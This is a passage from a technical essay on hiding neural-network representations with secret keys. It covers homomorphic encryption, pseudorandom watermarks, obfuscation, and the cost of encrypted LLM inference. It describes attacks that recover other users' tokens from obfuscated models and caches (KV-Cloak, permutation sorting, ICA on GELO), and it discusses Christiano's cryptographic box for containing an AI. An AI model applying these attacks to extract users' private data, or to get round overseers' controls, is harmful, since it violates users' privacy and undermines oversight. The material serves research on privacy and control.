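For the digit 3, take a = 456 and e = 1. The product 456 × 123 leaves a remainder of 32, so b = 32 + 10 + 3 = 45. For the digit 4, take a = 700 and e = 2. The remainder is now 14, so b = 14 + 20 + 4 = 38. The two codes are (456, 45) and (700, 38). To read the first, the overseer computes b − a·s = 45 − 32 = 13 and keeps the last digit, 3.

Without the noise, anyone who knew the digit behind a single code could solve b − m = a·s for the key. The noise makes every such equation slightly wrong. This gives little protection in the toy version, because a mapper can try all 1001 keys. Real schemes have hundreds or thousands of secret numbers. The usual way to solve for them is to combine equations until the unknowns cancel, but this also combines the errors until only noise is left. Cryptographers work on the assumption that no feasible program can tell such pairs (a, b) from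 random numbers.

To add the digits, the model adds their codes part by part and gets (155, 83). The overseer computes 155 × 123, takes the remainder, 46, and subtracts it from 83 to get 37. The last digit, 7, is the answer. The 37 is the sum of 13 and 24, which are the original digits with their noise attached.

Multiplication works because each code stands for the number b − a·s, and the product of two such numbers expands to

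(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The model can compute b₁b₂, a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ and a₁a₂ without knowing s. They come to 709, 780 and 882. The overseer puts in s = 123 and gets 312, which is 13 × 24. Its last digit is 2, as it should be for 3 × 4 = 12. (Practical schemes then shorten the three-part code back to two parts, with the help of extra data that the overseer publishes.)

But the noise has grown, and one more multiplication by the code for 3 gives the wrong answer. The result should be 36, with last digit 6, but the number underneath would be 312 × 13 = 4056. Because that is larger than 1001, the overseer recovers only the remainder, 52, and reads 2. A larger modulus only delays the problem, since noise adds up in every sum and multiplies in every product.

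Decrypting and re-encrypting would remove the accumulated noise, but only the keyholder can decrypt. Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, was to have the model run the decryption procedure under encryption. The overseer publishes the key s in encrypted form. The model takes a noisy code, whose parts a and b it can see, and uses the encrypted s to subtract a·s from b and keep the last digit. The result is a new code for the same digit. Its noise comes from running the procedure and does not depend on how noisy the old code was. If the scheme can tolerate the noise from the decryption procedure plus one further operation, the model can go on computing indefinitely.

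Publishing a key encrypted under itself requires an extra assumption, called circular security. Kanpak and Unat (2026) point out in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* that every deployed scheme with bootstrapping relies on it. Their system uses CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic on long lists of numbers. With their settings, a ciphertext allows 13 multiplications in a row before it needs a bootstrap, which takes about a thousand times as long as a multiplication.

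### Relations that exist only under the key

Suppose the overseer encrypts the embeddings of iron, copper and sugar in this way. Distances between the ciphertexts are useless to a mapper, because two encryptions of iron look no more alike than an encryption of iron and one of sugar. The model can still compute the inner product of every pair of originals and so build the whole table XᵀX, which exposes a rotated code. But every entry in this table is a ciphertext, so a mapper couldn't tell whether iron is closer to copper or to sugar, even with the complete table.

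The mapper could also run the alignment itself under encryption. Dar's method for matching two sets of embeddings consists of arithmetic and comparisons, which polynomials can approximate, so in principle the mapper could apply it to the encrypted code and its own reference set. This would produce a correct dictionary that only the overseer could read.

So the first two premises of the pessimistic argument fail in the form the argument needs. A useful code keeps the relations its task depends on, and the overseer's decoder relies on them, but a mapper can compare them with its reference set only if it can detect them.

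The security of homomorphic encryption here depends on the assumption that learning with errors is computationally hard. Kanpak and Unat state that everything the server running the model sees, including all intermediate results, is computationally indistinguishable from encryptions of zero. They estimate that the fastest known attack on their settings takes about 2¹⁴⁰ operations, and they claim security only against classical computers. Nobody has proved that learning with errors is hard, and a proof is unlikely soon because it would settle whether P equals NP. The masked digits need no hardness assumption, so they, rather than homomorphic encryption, are the strict refutation.

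A recent attack shows how far a randomized code can fall short of this standard. Language-model services often store the numbers a model has computed for earlier words so that it doesn't have to compute them again. KV-Cloak, a scheme for protecting this store, applies secret linear transformations that stay the same from one request to the next, then puts the rows of each block in a new random order. Its designers counted b! possible orders for a block of b rows. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that avoids searching through these orders by submitting a prompt that repeats a single token (a word or part of a word). The rows are then identical except for a marker row that the scheme adds, so shuffling them can produce only b distinguishable results. The differences between these results expose the secret transformations.

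In tests on 3,000 real user prompts, the attack recovered every token in other users' blocks, though not their order. The attacker must be able to submit prompts under the same secrets and read the stored blocks. Yi and colleagues recommend replacing the shuffle with ordinary authenticated encryption, which is practical here because nobody needs to compute on the blocks while they are encrypted.

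### Information that is there but out of reach

Mutual information assumes a mapper with unlimited computing power, and by that measure homomorphically encrypted codes reveal everything, because the published data normally determine the key. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), offers a better measure. It begins with a family V of predictors that some party is able to run. Each predictor f looks at the code Z and assigns a probability to every possible value of the concept C. The uncertainty that remains for this party is the score of its best predictor,

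H_V(C | Z) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(C | Z)],

and the usable information is the improvement over the best predictor that ignores the code:

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

If one compound in twenty is poisonous, a predictor that ignores the code can do no better than assign every compound a 5% chance of being poisonous, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty per compound. The overseer decrypts the code and has no uncertainty left. If V contains only feasible programs without the key, and the encryption is secure, no predictor in V can get noticeably below 0.286 bits. The readability gap is the information the code gives a keyholder minus what it gives a party without the key, so here it is about 0.286 bits, which is all the uncertainty there was to remove. For a mapper with unlimited time, the same code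 has a gap of zero.

Processing a code never increases mutual information, but it can increase usable information, as when Dar's alignment makes a rotated embedding readable. A gap between the two measured with one kind of predictor may therefore close with a better one. Unlike rotation, encryption is claimed to be secure against every feasible program, including those nobody has thought of yet, but this claim rests on an unproven assumption.

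### Messages that only a keyholder can detect

In homomorphic encryption, the model works on numbers that look random. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced a second cryptographic tool, which lets a model work in the ordinary way while a keyholder reads something in its output that others cannot detect.

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message, so that a reader can recover it after some of the bits have flipped. Redundancy is structure, and structure is usually visible. Christ and Gunn's construction hides it in secret parity checks. These are small sets of positions whose bits always add up to an even number. The sender then flips a random fraction of the bits. If each bit flips with probability p, a check on t positions still passes with probability

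(1 + (1 − 2p)ᵗ) / 2.

With p = 0.1 and t = 3, a message passes each check about 76% of the time, whereas a random string passes half the time. Over 1,000 independent checks, the keyholder would count around 756 passes for a message and around 500 for random bits, give or take 16. Three positions would be too few for security, so real codes use longer checks. A party that doesn't know the positions has to find them in noisy data. Christ and Gunn show that, under assumptions related to learning with errors, no feasible program can tell such a string from random bits.

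Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) used this in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*. The kind of image generator they studied starts from a list of random numbers and gradually turns it into a picture. They kept the sizes of these numbers random but took their plus and minus signs from a pseudorandom code. The pictures are as good as before by any test a feasible program could run. The keyholder reads the watermark by running the generator backwards to estimate the starting numbers, then checking their signs. They could embed 512 bits robustly in images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, and up to 2,500 bits if nobody tried to remove the watermark.

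The watermark is a real case of a signal in a working network's output that a keyholder can read and nobody else can find. But its message, which might be a serial number, was chosen in advance and doesn't reveal what the generator represents about dogs or faces. To hide the network's own concepts this way, someone would first have to read them out of the network, where they would still exist in an ordinary, mappable form.

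### Answers that the model cannot read

The obvious objection to homomorphic encryption is that the model cannot use its answer. In the first example, the model returned 1, and only the overseer learned that this meant 7.

The restriction is milder than it looks as long as the computation stays encrypted, because a model can act on a hidden result by processing every option and multiplying the wrong ones by encrypted zeros. Kanpak and Unat built a system in which a server generates text it cannot decrypt. At each step the model scores every token, and an encrypted selection turns the scores into a list with a 1 at the selected token and 0 everywhere else. The server multiplies this list by its entire table of embeddings, which leaves the selected token's embedding, still encrypted, as input for the next step.

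This stops working when the computation has to interact with the outside world. The server in this system cannot detect the marker that ends a text, so the user has to set the number of tokens beforehand. An encrypted model also could not open a valve or fetch a web page unless a keyholder decrypted its output.

The keyholder also has to be careful with decrypted results. Kanpak and Unat mention a known attack that uses them to recover the key of an approximate scheme such as CKKS. Their system avoids this attack because the user never sends a decrypted result back. In the toy scheme, if the overseer published 13, the digit with its noise still attached, anyone could solve 45 − 456s = 13 modulo 1001, whose only solution is the key, s = 123. An overseer who feeds readings back into training would have to strip or blur the noise first.

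Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw an advantage in the isolation. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, he proposed running a potentially dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption. The computer hosting it would handle only ciphertexts, and the AI could affect the world only through outputs its operators chose to decrypt, perhaps only those that passed an automatic safety check. He acknowledged that this would take a great deal of computation. A persuasive or harmful output could also still do harm once decrypted. But the proposal, made only a year after Gentry's construction, shows that people interested in AI safety saw the possibilities early.

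A limit that matters more for the question here is that the encryption in Christiano's box hides the AI's computation from outsiders without changing it. The network still performs approximately the same arithmetic on the same embeddings, with the same distances and angles between them. If the chemistry AI ran under encryption and received human text encrypted under the same key, it could connect its own concepts with human ones just as it could without encryption. Homomorphic encryption is therefore a counterexample when the mapper is an outsider or the operator of the server, but not when the mapper is the encrypted network itself.

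Most published systems also leave the network's general dictionary open. In Kanpak and Unat's system, the server holds the weights unencrypted, and only the user's data is encrypted. The same is true of the system that Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. Anyone with those weights can feed the network ordinary sentences, collect the embeddings and align them in the usual way. The encryption hides which concepts are present in a particular user's prompt. An overseer who wanted to hide the dictionary too would have to encrypt the weights. Even the weighted sums would then require multiplying ciphertexts together, which takes more computation.

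### Building the key into the weights

The overseer might instead give the network the key, so that it could decrypt its input, compute on the decrypted data and act on the answer. Anyone who copied the weights would then have the key too, unless the overseer could use program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but reveals nothing beyond its answers.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) proved, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, that no method can do this for every program. The core of the proof uses two programs. The first contains two long secret strings, α and β. It outputs β when its input is α, and 0 for any other input. The second takes a program as its input, runs it on α and outputs 1 if the result is β. Someone who can only submit inputs to the two programs cannot tell the first from a program that always outputs 0 without guessing α.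 Someone who has the first program's text, however scrambled, can submit that text to the second program and get a 1. The text of a working program can therefore reveal something that its outputs do not. The paper also extends the argument to single programs.

This rules out a universal method, but it doesn't show that a particular neural network is impossible to obfuscate. Barak and colleagues also suggested a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which one a scrambled version came from. Garg, Gentry and colleagues (2013) proposed the first candidate in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for All Circuits*. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) based a construction on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years, in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded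 Assumptions*.

The weaker goal is strong enough to yield functional encryption, as the paper by Garg and colleagues shows. The overseer can issue a restricted key for one function f, and its holder learns f(x) from an encryption of x and nothing else about x. If f predicts melting points, the chemistry AI could see each compound's melting point, while the overseer, with the full key, could also read whether the compound was poisonous. A mapper would learn only what the melting points reveal. This is the closest thing in cryptography to the code that the developers want, but it requires someone to already have f, and the known general constructions are far too slow for anything like a modern neural network.

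### What encrypted language models cost

By contrast, researchers have now run real language models under homomorphic encryption and timed them. Some of the published figures give the time to process a prompt once, and are easy to confuse with those that give the time for each further token, which matters for generating text.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem with a way to store and reuse the encrypted results for earlier tokens. It estimates, from the timings of separate parts, that Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, would take 1.61 minutes per token on one A100 graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, one of the model's 32 layers took 478 seconds, and bootstrapping accounted for three-quarters of that time. At that rate, each token would take more than four hours.

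CryptoGen, the system in *Secure Transformer Generation with Encrypted KV-Cache Reuse* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2026), avoids most bootstrapping by keeping the user online. It uses homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums. For the other steps, the server subtracts a random mask from the encrypted value and sends the result to the user, who decrypts it and sees only a masked number. The server and user then finish the step together, each holding one part of the value. This is the masked addition described at the start, with a second party added to help with the steps that masking alone cannot do.

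The other systems in the table work on prompts. *Cerium* (2025) divides the computation among several graphics processors, and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compiler to plan the division.

| System | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one A100 | 97 s per token (estimated) |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | one H100 | 544 s per token, after 4,630 s for the prompt |
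| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 base | 16-core processor, user online | about 115 s per token at a length of 64 tokens, 787 s at 512 (12 times the measured layer) |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100 | 366 s for a 128-token prompt |
| *Cerium* | Llama-3-8B | several processors | 43 s to the first token |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | one H100; eight H100s | 94.5 s; 25.3 s for a prompt with 128 private tokens |

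GPT-2 small and GPT-2 base are the same design, with about 124 million parameters. Kanpak and Unat's system takes longer per token on this model than Yu and colleagues' system takes on one some sixty times larger, but the two figures measure different things. Kanpak and Unat ran the whole generation loop under encryption, including the choice of each token, whereas Yu and colleagues supplied the tokens from outside. The systems also arrange their data differently. Kanpak and Unat projected that, with their own method, the bootstraps alone would take about 26 minutes per token on Llama-3-8B.

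Without encryption, a model of that size typically produces tens of tokens a second on one such processor, so even the most favourable estimate implies a slowdown of several thousand times. Encrypted computation is quickly getting faster, though. Fan and colleagues processed their prompt in 366 seconds, compared with 1,652 seconds for a layout based on an earlier system. With different algorithms on the same type of processor, You and colleagues needed only 94.5 seconds. *ROSETTA* (2026) claims that combining two encryption schemes speeds up generation further.

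Accuracy is less of an obstacle. CKKS can only add and multiply, so developers replace the other functions in a network with polynomials that approximate them well over a limited range of inputs. Yu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B predicted a standard set of Wikipedia articles as well with these replacements as without them. Kanpak and Unat compared a small encrypted model with an unencrypted version on prompts of every length from 40 to 52 tokens, and the two chose different tokens only at 48. Task competence therefore seems achievable if running time doesn't matter.

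Cryptographic inference is too slow for companies that serve millions of users. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that users notice delays of more than a tenth of a second, and cite one cryptographic system that takes about eight minutes per token. They conclude that such methods are impractical for industry, and instead propose scrambling the model's vocabulary and weights with a secret key, which lets the model run at nearly full speed.

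## The view that keyed transformations protect enough in practice

AloePri, the scrambling method that Lin and colleagues propose, is much less secure than encryption but faster. Its designers aim for adjustable protection against attackers with limited means and promise nothing against the worst possible attacker. Many engineers think about keyed codes this way. A developer who cannot wait minutes for every token can pick a fast secret transformation, run the best available attacks on it and measure how much they recover. The developer needs to know how much access and effort it would take to map the code, but the pessimistic argument shows at most that somebody could do it.

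Most of the evidence for and against this view therefore comes from attacks. Several fast schemes have failed badly, and those failures shaped much of the design of the newer ones.

### One key for the data and the weights

Scrambling only the data, and not the model's weights, makes the answers worse because the weights are fitted to the original coordinates. Lin and colleagues reimplemented an earlier method that adds learned noise to embeddings and tested it on a model with 14 billion parameters. Its score on MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge, fell from 82% to 30%, and a trained attacker still recovered 98.6% of the tokens.

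The remedy is to change the weights to match. A linear layer, the simplest part of a network, multiplies a row of numbers x by a matrix of weights W. The keyholder picks a secret matrix P that has an inverse, and gives the server xP in place of x and P⁻¹W in place of W. The secret then cancels:

(xP)(P⁻¹W) = xW.

Suppose x is (1, 2) and the weights are 3 and 4, so the answer is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If the rows of P are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the server receives (4, 3) and the weights −1 and 5. It computes 4 × (−1) + 3 × 5, which is also 11. The keyholder can disguise the weights once, in advance, so the server does no extra work.

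A linear layer alone can work with any invertible P, including one that stretches some directions and squashes others. Such a key would change the distances between codes, so the proof that rotations preserve all relations would not apply to it. But the other parts of a network work with far fewer keys.

Between linear layers, a network applies an activation function to each number separately. One of the simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so (1, −3) becomes (1, 0). The disguise lasts through this step only if applying P before it gives the same result as applying P after it. With the P above, the results differ. Applying P first turns (1, −3) into (−1, −2), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), while applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which P turns into (2, 1). A key that only reorders the numbers meets the condition because the activation function treats every number the same way.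 Multiplying a number by a positive factor also works with ReLU, but not with SiLU, a smoother function common in current models.

Normalization layers rescale each code to a standard size, so the key must preserve length. The same P turns (1, 2), which has length 2.24, into (4, 3), which has length 5, but it shortens (1, −1), which has length 1.41, to (1, 0), which has length 1. No single constant can correct both changes. Attention layers restrict the key further, because in many models they record word order by rotating pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the word's position. A key that is exactly compatible with these rotations can do little more to each pair than rotate or rescale it.

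The keyholder could remove P before each awkward step and restore it afterwards, but whoever carries out the step would see the undisguised numbers. A key that stays in place through a whole network must therefore be close to a rotation in some places and to a permutation in others. Such keys leave relational geometry intact, as the pessimistic argument assumes.

### What shuffling leaves in place

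Permutations are the least disruptive keyed transformations, and several schemes depend on them. *CENTAUR* (2024) notes that randomly reordering a code of more than 768 numbers leaves fewer than 0.13% of them in place, and concludes that an attack that doesn't try to crack the permutation is impractical. Without the permutation, one attack recovered over 90% of the private data. *PermLLM* (2024) combines random permutation with cryptographic protocols and, as Yi and colleagues note, treats the huge number of possible orders as a barrier to attack.

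Reordering the numbers in a word's code does not change which numbers it contains. If the code is (0.3, −1.2, 0.7), an attacker who sorts it gets (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7) whatever order the keyholder chose. A sorted list of several hundred precise decimals is still nearly unique, so an attacker who can work out the undisguised code for each word only has to sort the disguised and undisguised codes and look for matches.

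Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) turned this into an attack in *Hidden No More*. According to Yi and colleagues, the attack rebuilds a prompt by trying candidate tokens after the text recovered so far and keeping the one whose code best matches what the attacker observed. They say it sorts the coordinates to cancel any shuffling. The attacker needs access to the model to compute the candidates' codes. In a model that reads from left to right, each token's code depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt takes at most 5 million comparisons, although there are 10²⁵⁰ possible prompts. The attack works on schemes that permute the codes without mixing them in any other way.

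Some schemes are weaker still because they apply one fixed permutation to the model's weights. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) describes two of these, STIP and KV-Shield. In STIP, the operator of the machine running the model holds W′ = πᵀW, where π is the secret permutation. If the original weights W are public, the operator can recover π by matching the rows of W′ to those of W, even before any user sends a prompt. This attack would fail if the developer had kept W secret.

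### A secret vocabulary, noise and matrices that cancel

AloePri, from ByteDance and Nanjing University, aims to protect users of public models whose weights the server already knows. The user disguises the model once and installs the disguised copy on the server. The core of the key is a secret permutation of the vocabulary that makes every token stand for another. Prompts and replies are both sent as nonsense text in this cipher, and the user decodes the replies.

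The server could undo this by comparing the disguised embedding table with the public one. To prevent that, the user adds random noise to the table and then multiplies the weights throughout the model by secret matrices that cancel from one layer to the next.

Lin and colleagues call the general method covariant obfuscation. Let f(x, θ) be the model's answer to the input x with the weights θ. Let φ_X, φ_Θ and φ_Y be the disguises for inputs, weights and answers, and let f̃ be the computation that the server runs. Their commutation condition is

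E[d(f̃(φ_X(x), φ_Θ(θ)), φ_Y(f(x, θ)))] ≤ e,

where d measures distance and e is the permitted error. In other words, disguising everything and then computing must give nearly the same result as computing first and disguising the answer. The user must also be able to undo φ_Y exactly. The linear layer above meets the condition with no error at all.

The method lets engineers design each layer's disguise separately and then join the layers. If one layer introduces an error e₁ and the next an error e₂, the total error is at most M·e₁ + e₂, where M is the largest factor by which the second layer can magnify a difference in its input.

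AloePri's design follows each layer's restrictions. In the feed-forward layers, it only permutes numbers and, where no activation function prevents it, rescales them. In the attention layers, it rotates and rescales coordinate pairs. It also swaps some nearby pairs, which introduces a small error because each pair rotates at its own rate, but this barely affects accuracy. The matrices between layers are rotations with some added distortion and 256 extra coordinates. Normalization corrects for their average effect on length, so it is slightly inaccurate for each individual code.

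The disguise reduces speed and accuracy only slightly. On DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, it took eight hours to prepare and then added about half a millisecond to the 19 milliseconds each token normally takes. Accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 0 to 3.5%.

To test the secrecy, Lin and colleagues adapted an attack from *Hidden No More*. The attacker multiplies disguised weight matrices together so that the secret matrices between them cancel. This leaves a product that the attacker can also compute from the public model, except that its rows and columns are out of order and noise has blurred it. The attacker sorts the numbers in each row to remove the effect of the column order, matches the rows to the public ones, and lets the results from all layers vote. The abstract reports that attacks recovered fewer than 5% of tokens, but this figure belongs to the largest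 model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 65.9% | 63.5% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus (671B) | 91.7% | 90.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-MoE (30B) | 84.8% | 84.5% | 5.9% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 83.5% | 83.6% | 10.1% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 78.9% | 79.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.6% | 86.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.6% | 84.6% | 25.1% |

A quarter of the tokens is rarely enough to read a text, and the attack extracted under 3% of the names, addresses and other personal details from each model. But the results vary almost tenfold between models, with no obvious relation to size. The attack recovered the least from the Llama model, although its embedding table had only half as much noise as the others. A user disguising a different model could not predict from these results how much would leak.

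Much of the protection comes from the noise. When Lin and colleagues halved it on another 14-billion-parameter model, the attack recovered over 30% of tokens, compared with 13.5% in their main test of that model. They also removed parts of the disguise and tested what remained against an attacker who searches for a text that reproduces the model's internal states. With noise alone, this attacker recovered 40% of tokens from the hidden states, which are the codes that pass between layers, and 87% from the attention scores. Adding the secret matrices cut recovery from the hidden states to under 1% but did not reduce recovery from the attention scores, because the matrices cancel out of those scores. Recovery from the scores fell to zero only when they also shuffled the attention heads and coordinate pairs.

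This fits the pessimistic argument quite well. Attention scores are relations between the tokens of a text, and a key that changed every coordinate left them intact. Shuffling then defeated an attacker that could not handle shuffles. An attacker that first sorted or matched the heads might do better.

The vocabulary cipher stays the same from one message to the next, so common tokens stay common, and an attacker can try to identify them by comparing frequencies with other text. An attacker using a different part of the same collection of medical questions found the right token among its 100 best guesses 16.5% of the time. With general text instead, this fell to 1%. A program that learns to solve substitution ciphers produced nothing readable. However, frequencies become clearer as messages accumulate, and changing the cipher means disguising the model again.

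Lin and colleagues also prove a privacy bound, in the style of differential privacy, which limits how much the server's view can change when the user's text changes. It applies when the user randomly replaces some tokens before encoding them. If replacement alone has the bound ε₁, the combination with AloePri has the bound

ε₁ − ε₁² / (4(n − 1)ε₂),

where n is the size of the vocabulary and ε₂ grows as the noise hides the permutation less well. The second term is the guaranteed benefit of AloePri. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and the recommended noise, ε₂ comes to over a million, so if ε₁ is 10 the benefit is less than a billionth. The real protection may be much greater than the proof guarantees, but the evidence for it is the failure of the attacks.

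### Reusing a key and replacing it

KV-Cloak, the scheme for stored model states that was broken with a repeated token, shows the risk of reusing a key. Yi and colleagues found that a 2,048-token prompt was always enough to work out the secrets KV-Cloak reused, and that the calculation took one or two seconds on the two small models they timed. The attacker could then read other users' blocks without sending anything more.

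The recovered tokens are unordered within each block, but this gives little protection. In 100 invented requests, an attacker who knew the surrounding text and had 100 candidates for a password, card number or similar detail picked the right one 97.5% of the time.

The attack works only if the keeper reuses secrets. When the keeper replaced all the lasting secrets, the attacker's old estimates recovered only 0.4% of tokens. Recovery returned to 100% once the attacker repeated the calibration under the new secrets, so replacing them occasionally only interrupts the attack.

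GELO takes this lesson as far as it will go and uses a new key for every batch of tokens. It assumes that the operator has a few processors with a trusted execution environment, hardware whose contents the operator cannot inspect, and many ordinary ones that an attacker may be watching. The trusted hardware runs the model but sends some of the largest multiplications to the ordinary processors. Before doing so, it blends the tokens of the batch. If H is the table of hidden states, with one row per token, it draws a random matrix A, sends U = AH, receives UW and recovers

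A⁻¹(AHW) = HW.

For two tokens with the codes (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), the trusted side might send the ordinary processor their sum, (1, 1, 3), and the first plus twice the second, (1, 2, 4). If all the weights are 1, the processor returns 5 and 7. The trusted side then computes 2 × 5 − 7 = 3 and 7 − 5 = 2, the correct answers for the two tokens. Activation functions and normalization don't restrict how the tokens can be blended, because the trusted side removes the blend before those steps.

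Belikov and Fedotov report that a model running with GELO chose the same next token as the ordinary model in every case at full precision, and in 98.8% of cases with one common 16-bit format. The blending itself added 20 to 30% to the running time at most batch sizes. Their first working system ran at 669 tokens a second, compared with 3,679 without GELO, mostly because of the time spent moving data between processors.

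### Can an attacker unmix a batch?

An attacker who sees a single blended batch faces a problem like separating the voices at a party using several recordings that each picked up every voice. Independent component analysis (ICA) often solves this problem. A sum of independent signals usually looks more like a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, than the individual signals do, so ICA searches for the combinations that look least Gaussian. If the original signals are already Gaussian, all their rotations look equally Gaussian, and ICA cannot recover the originals. In principle, Gaussian hidden states would therefore be safe from ICA.

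Real hidden states are not Gaussian. Belikov and Fedotov examined 10 million hidden states from Llama 2 7B and found that they had nearly equal lengths and varied mainly in about 123 of their 4,096 dimensions. Neither fact alone rules out a Gaussian distribution, since Gaussian points can also vary mainly in a few dimensions and have similar lengths when there are many dimensions. ICA results are stronger evidence. In blended batches of at least 256 tokens with only weak protection, ICA recovered about one row in twenty with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to the original (1 means the same direction). Typical rows scored around 0.5.

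If A were a rotation, it would leak even more, because AᵀA = I implies UᵀU = HᵀH, which tells the attacker exactly how the coordinates of the hidden states vary together. Belikov and Fedotov suggest using a matrix that is not a rotation, or adding shield rows, which are random vectors that the trusted side mixes in with the tokens. When shield rows made up 5% of the batch and were ten times as long as an average row, 95% of the rows that ICA recovered had a similarity below 0.28.

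Knowing some of the tokens in a batch did not help an attacker much with the others. The top scores for the unknown rows fell from 0.34 with no known rows to about 0.2 with 100, because subtracting the known rows also removed information about the rest. The scores rose again only when the attacker knew nearly the whole batch.

Belikov and Fedotov also trained neural networks with 60 million parameters as attackers, one of which had to identify the texts that had contributed to a batch. Under the shielding that defeated ICA, it assigned 39 to 50% of its probability to the right texts, depending on the embeddings, compared with about 6% for guessing. This would be enough to check whether a particular document was in use, although it does not recover anyone's words.

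Another network had to recover the individual hidden states. The evidence that this attack fails under strong mixing is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. A network trained on batches of two to eight texts, each with 8 to 96 tokens, did no better than chance. With the same shielding, a network trained only on batches of four texts with 64 tokens each put 27% of its probability on the right states, and 41% after a change to its training settings, compared with about 6.5% for chance. Those batches were within the first network's range, so its failure may have had more to do with how it was trained than with the mixing. Belikov and Fedotov found that mixing many more texts brought the attacker back to chance without any shields, but they did not try the better training settings there.

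Their tests also leave out a simple attack. In the example with two tokens, the third number in each original code is twice the first plus the second, so the same is true of every blend of them. In general, if a batch has fewer rows than coordinates, all its blends lie in the same restricted region as the originals, whatever A is. An attacker with the public model could compute the code for a guessed token and check whether it lies in that region. The attacker might then extend correct guesses one token at a time, as in *Hidden No More*, and rebuild a prompt without finding A.

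Relative to the unprotected version, GELO was fastest with batches of 256 or 512 rows. That is far fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 2 7B, and a few shield rows would enlarge the region only slightly. Rounding errors could make the test less reliable. So could the crowding of real codes into few dimensions, because wrong guesses would then fit almost as well as right ones. Experiments are needed to determine whether the test works. Belikov and Fedotov say that they offer no cryptographic proof.

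### Fresh keys, noise and attacks that nobody has tried

Fresh keys stop an attacker from reusing a secret learned from one message on another, but they cannot hide anything that every possible key leaves unchanged. Yi and colleagues tested this on a variant of KV-Cloak with secret rotations and rescaled rows. For each block of 16 tokens, they compared only the eigenvalues of its table of inner products, which no rotation alters. Without learning any secret, they picked the right text from 100 candidates for 258 of 602 prompts on a Qwen model and 402 of 602 on a Llama model. Guessing would have been right for about six prompts on each. Using a new rotation for every block would not have stopped this. GELO has the same leak if A is a rotation, which is another reason for the shield rows.

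Noise blurs these invariants, but it reduces accuracy in AloePri and capacity in GELO, where shield rows take the place of users' tokens. The kind of noise also matters. Yi and colleagues describe an attack on another scheme, which repeatedly drew its noise from the same small set of directions. The attacker found those directions with a few simple queries.

In AloePri, the noise is about as large as the entries of the embedding table, but it does not erase the secret permutation of the vocabulary. Each row has thousands of coordinates, so the random errors largely cancel, and someone who knew the secret matrix could still match most of the disguised rows to the public ones. The protection therefore depends on how hard the matrix is to find. Even and colleagues analysed a similar problem, with an unknown order, an unknown rotation and added noise, although AloePri's matrices are not exact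 rotations and its noise is not small. Nobody has shown that the problem is hard in AloePri's case, as cryptographers have at least tried to do for learning with errors.

The recovery rates for AloePri and GELO come from their own developers, who chose which attacks to run and how to tune them. Yi and colleagues list GELO among related designs but did not attack it. They tested KV-Cloak, *PermLLM* and a permutation scheme from *Hidden No More*. For the latter two, they showed only that a repeated token makes most shuffles indistinguishable, and did not recover text. They also cite half a dozen other 2026 attacks on related schemes, several of which exploit a secret that the defender reused. New attacks are appearing so quickly that a scheme that resists every attack its designers know may soon be broken.

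However, these attackers had an advantage that a mapper of an unfamiliar model would lack. The attacks on KV-Cloak and on permuted states, and the main attack on AloePri, all use the public base model to work out what the undisguised numbers should be. For KV-Cloak, the attacker computes the original code for every token in the vocabulary. This gives the attacker the best reference set a mapper could have, because it contains the same items that the keeper disguised, labelled and without noise. If the developers of the chemistry AI kept its weights secret, an outsider would have to use embeddings from some other model, and most of these attacks would be impossible. The recovery rates are therefore a poor guide to what that outsider would achieve, and a low rate such as AloePri's 4.8% is stronger evidence of protection than it looks, because the attacker had the public model to work from.

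If the model itself is the mapper, a secret vocabulary might help where encryption does not. An encrypted network still processes human text as usual if the text is encrypted under the same key. But if ordinary text accidentally reached an AloePri model without passing through the user's cipher, the model would treat every token as some other token. To learn anything about people from the text, it would have to solve it as a substitution cipher, comparing the patterns of words with those it knows. The cipher-solving program that Lin and colleagues tried could not do this, but it was a small, specialized program trained for their test, and a capable language model might do much better.

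## How much a secret key can hide from a mapper with unlimited computing power

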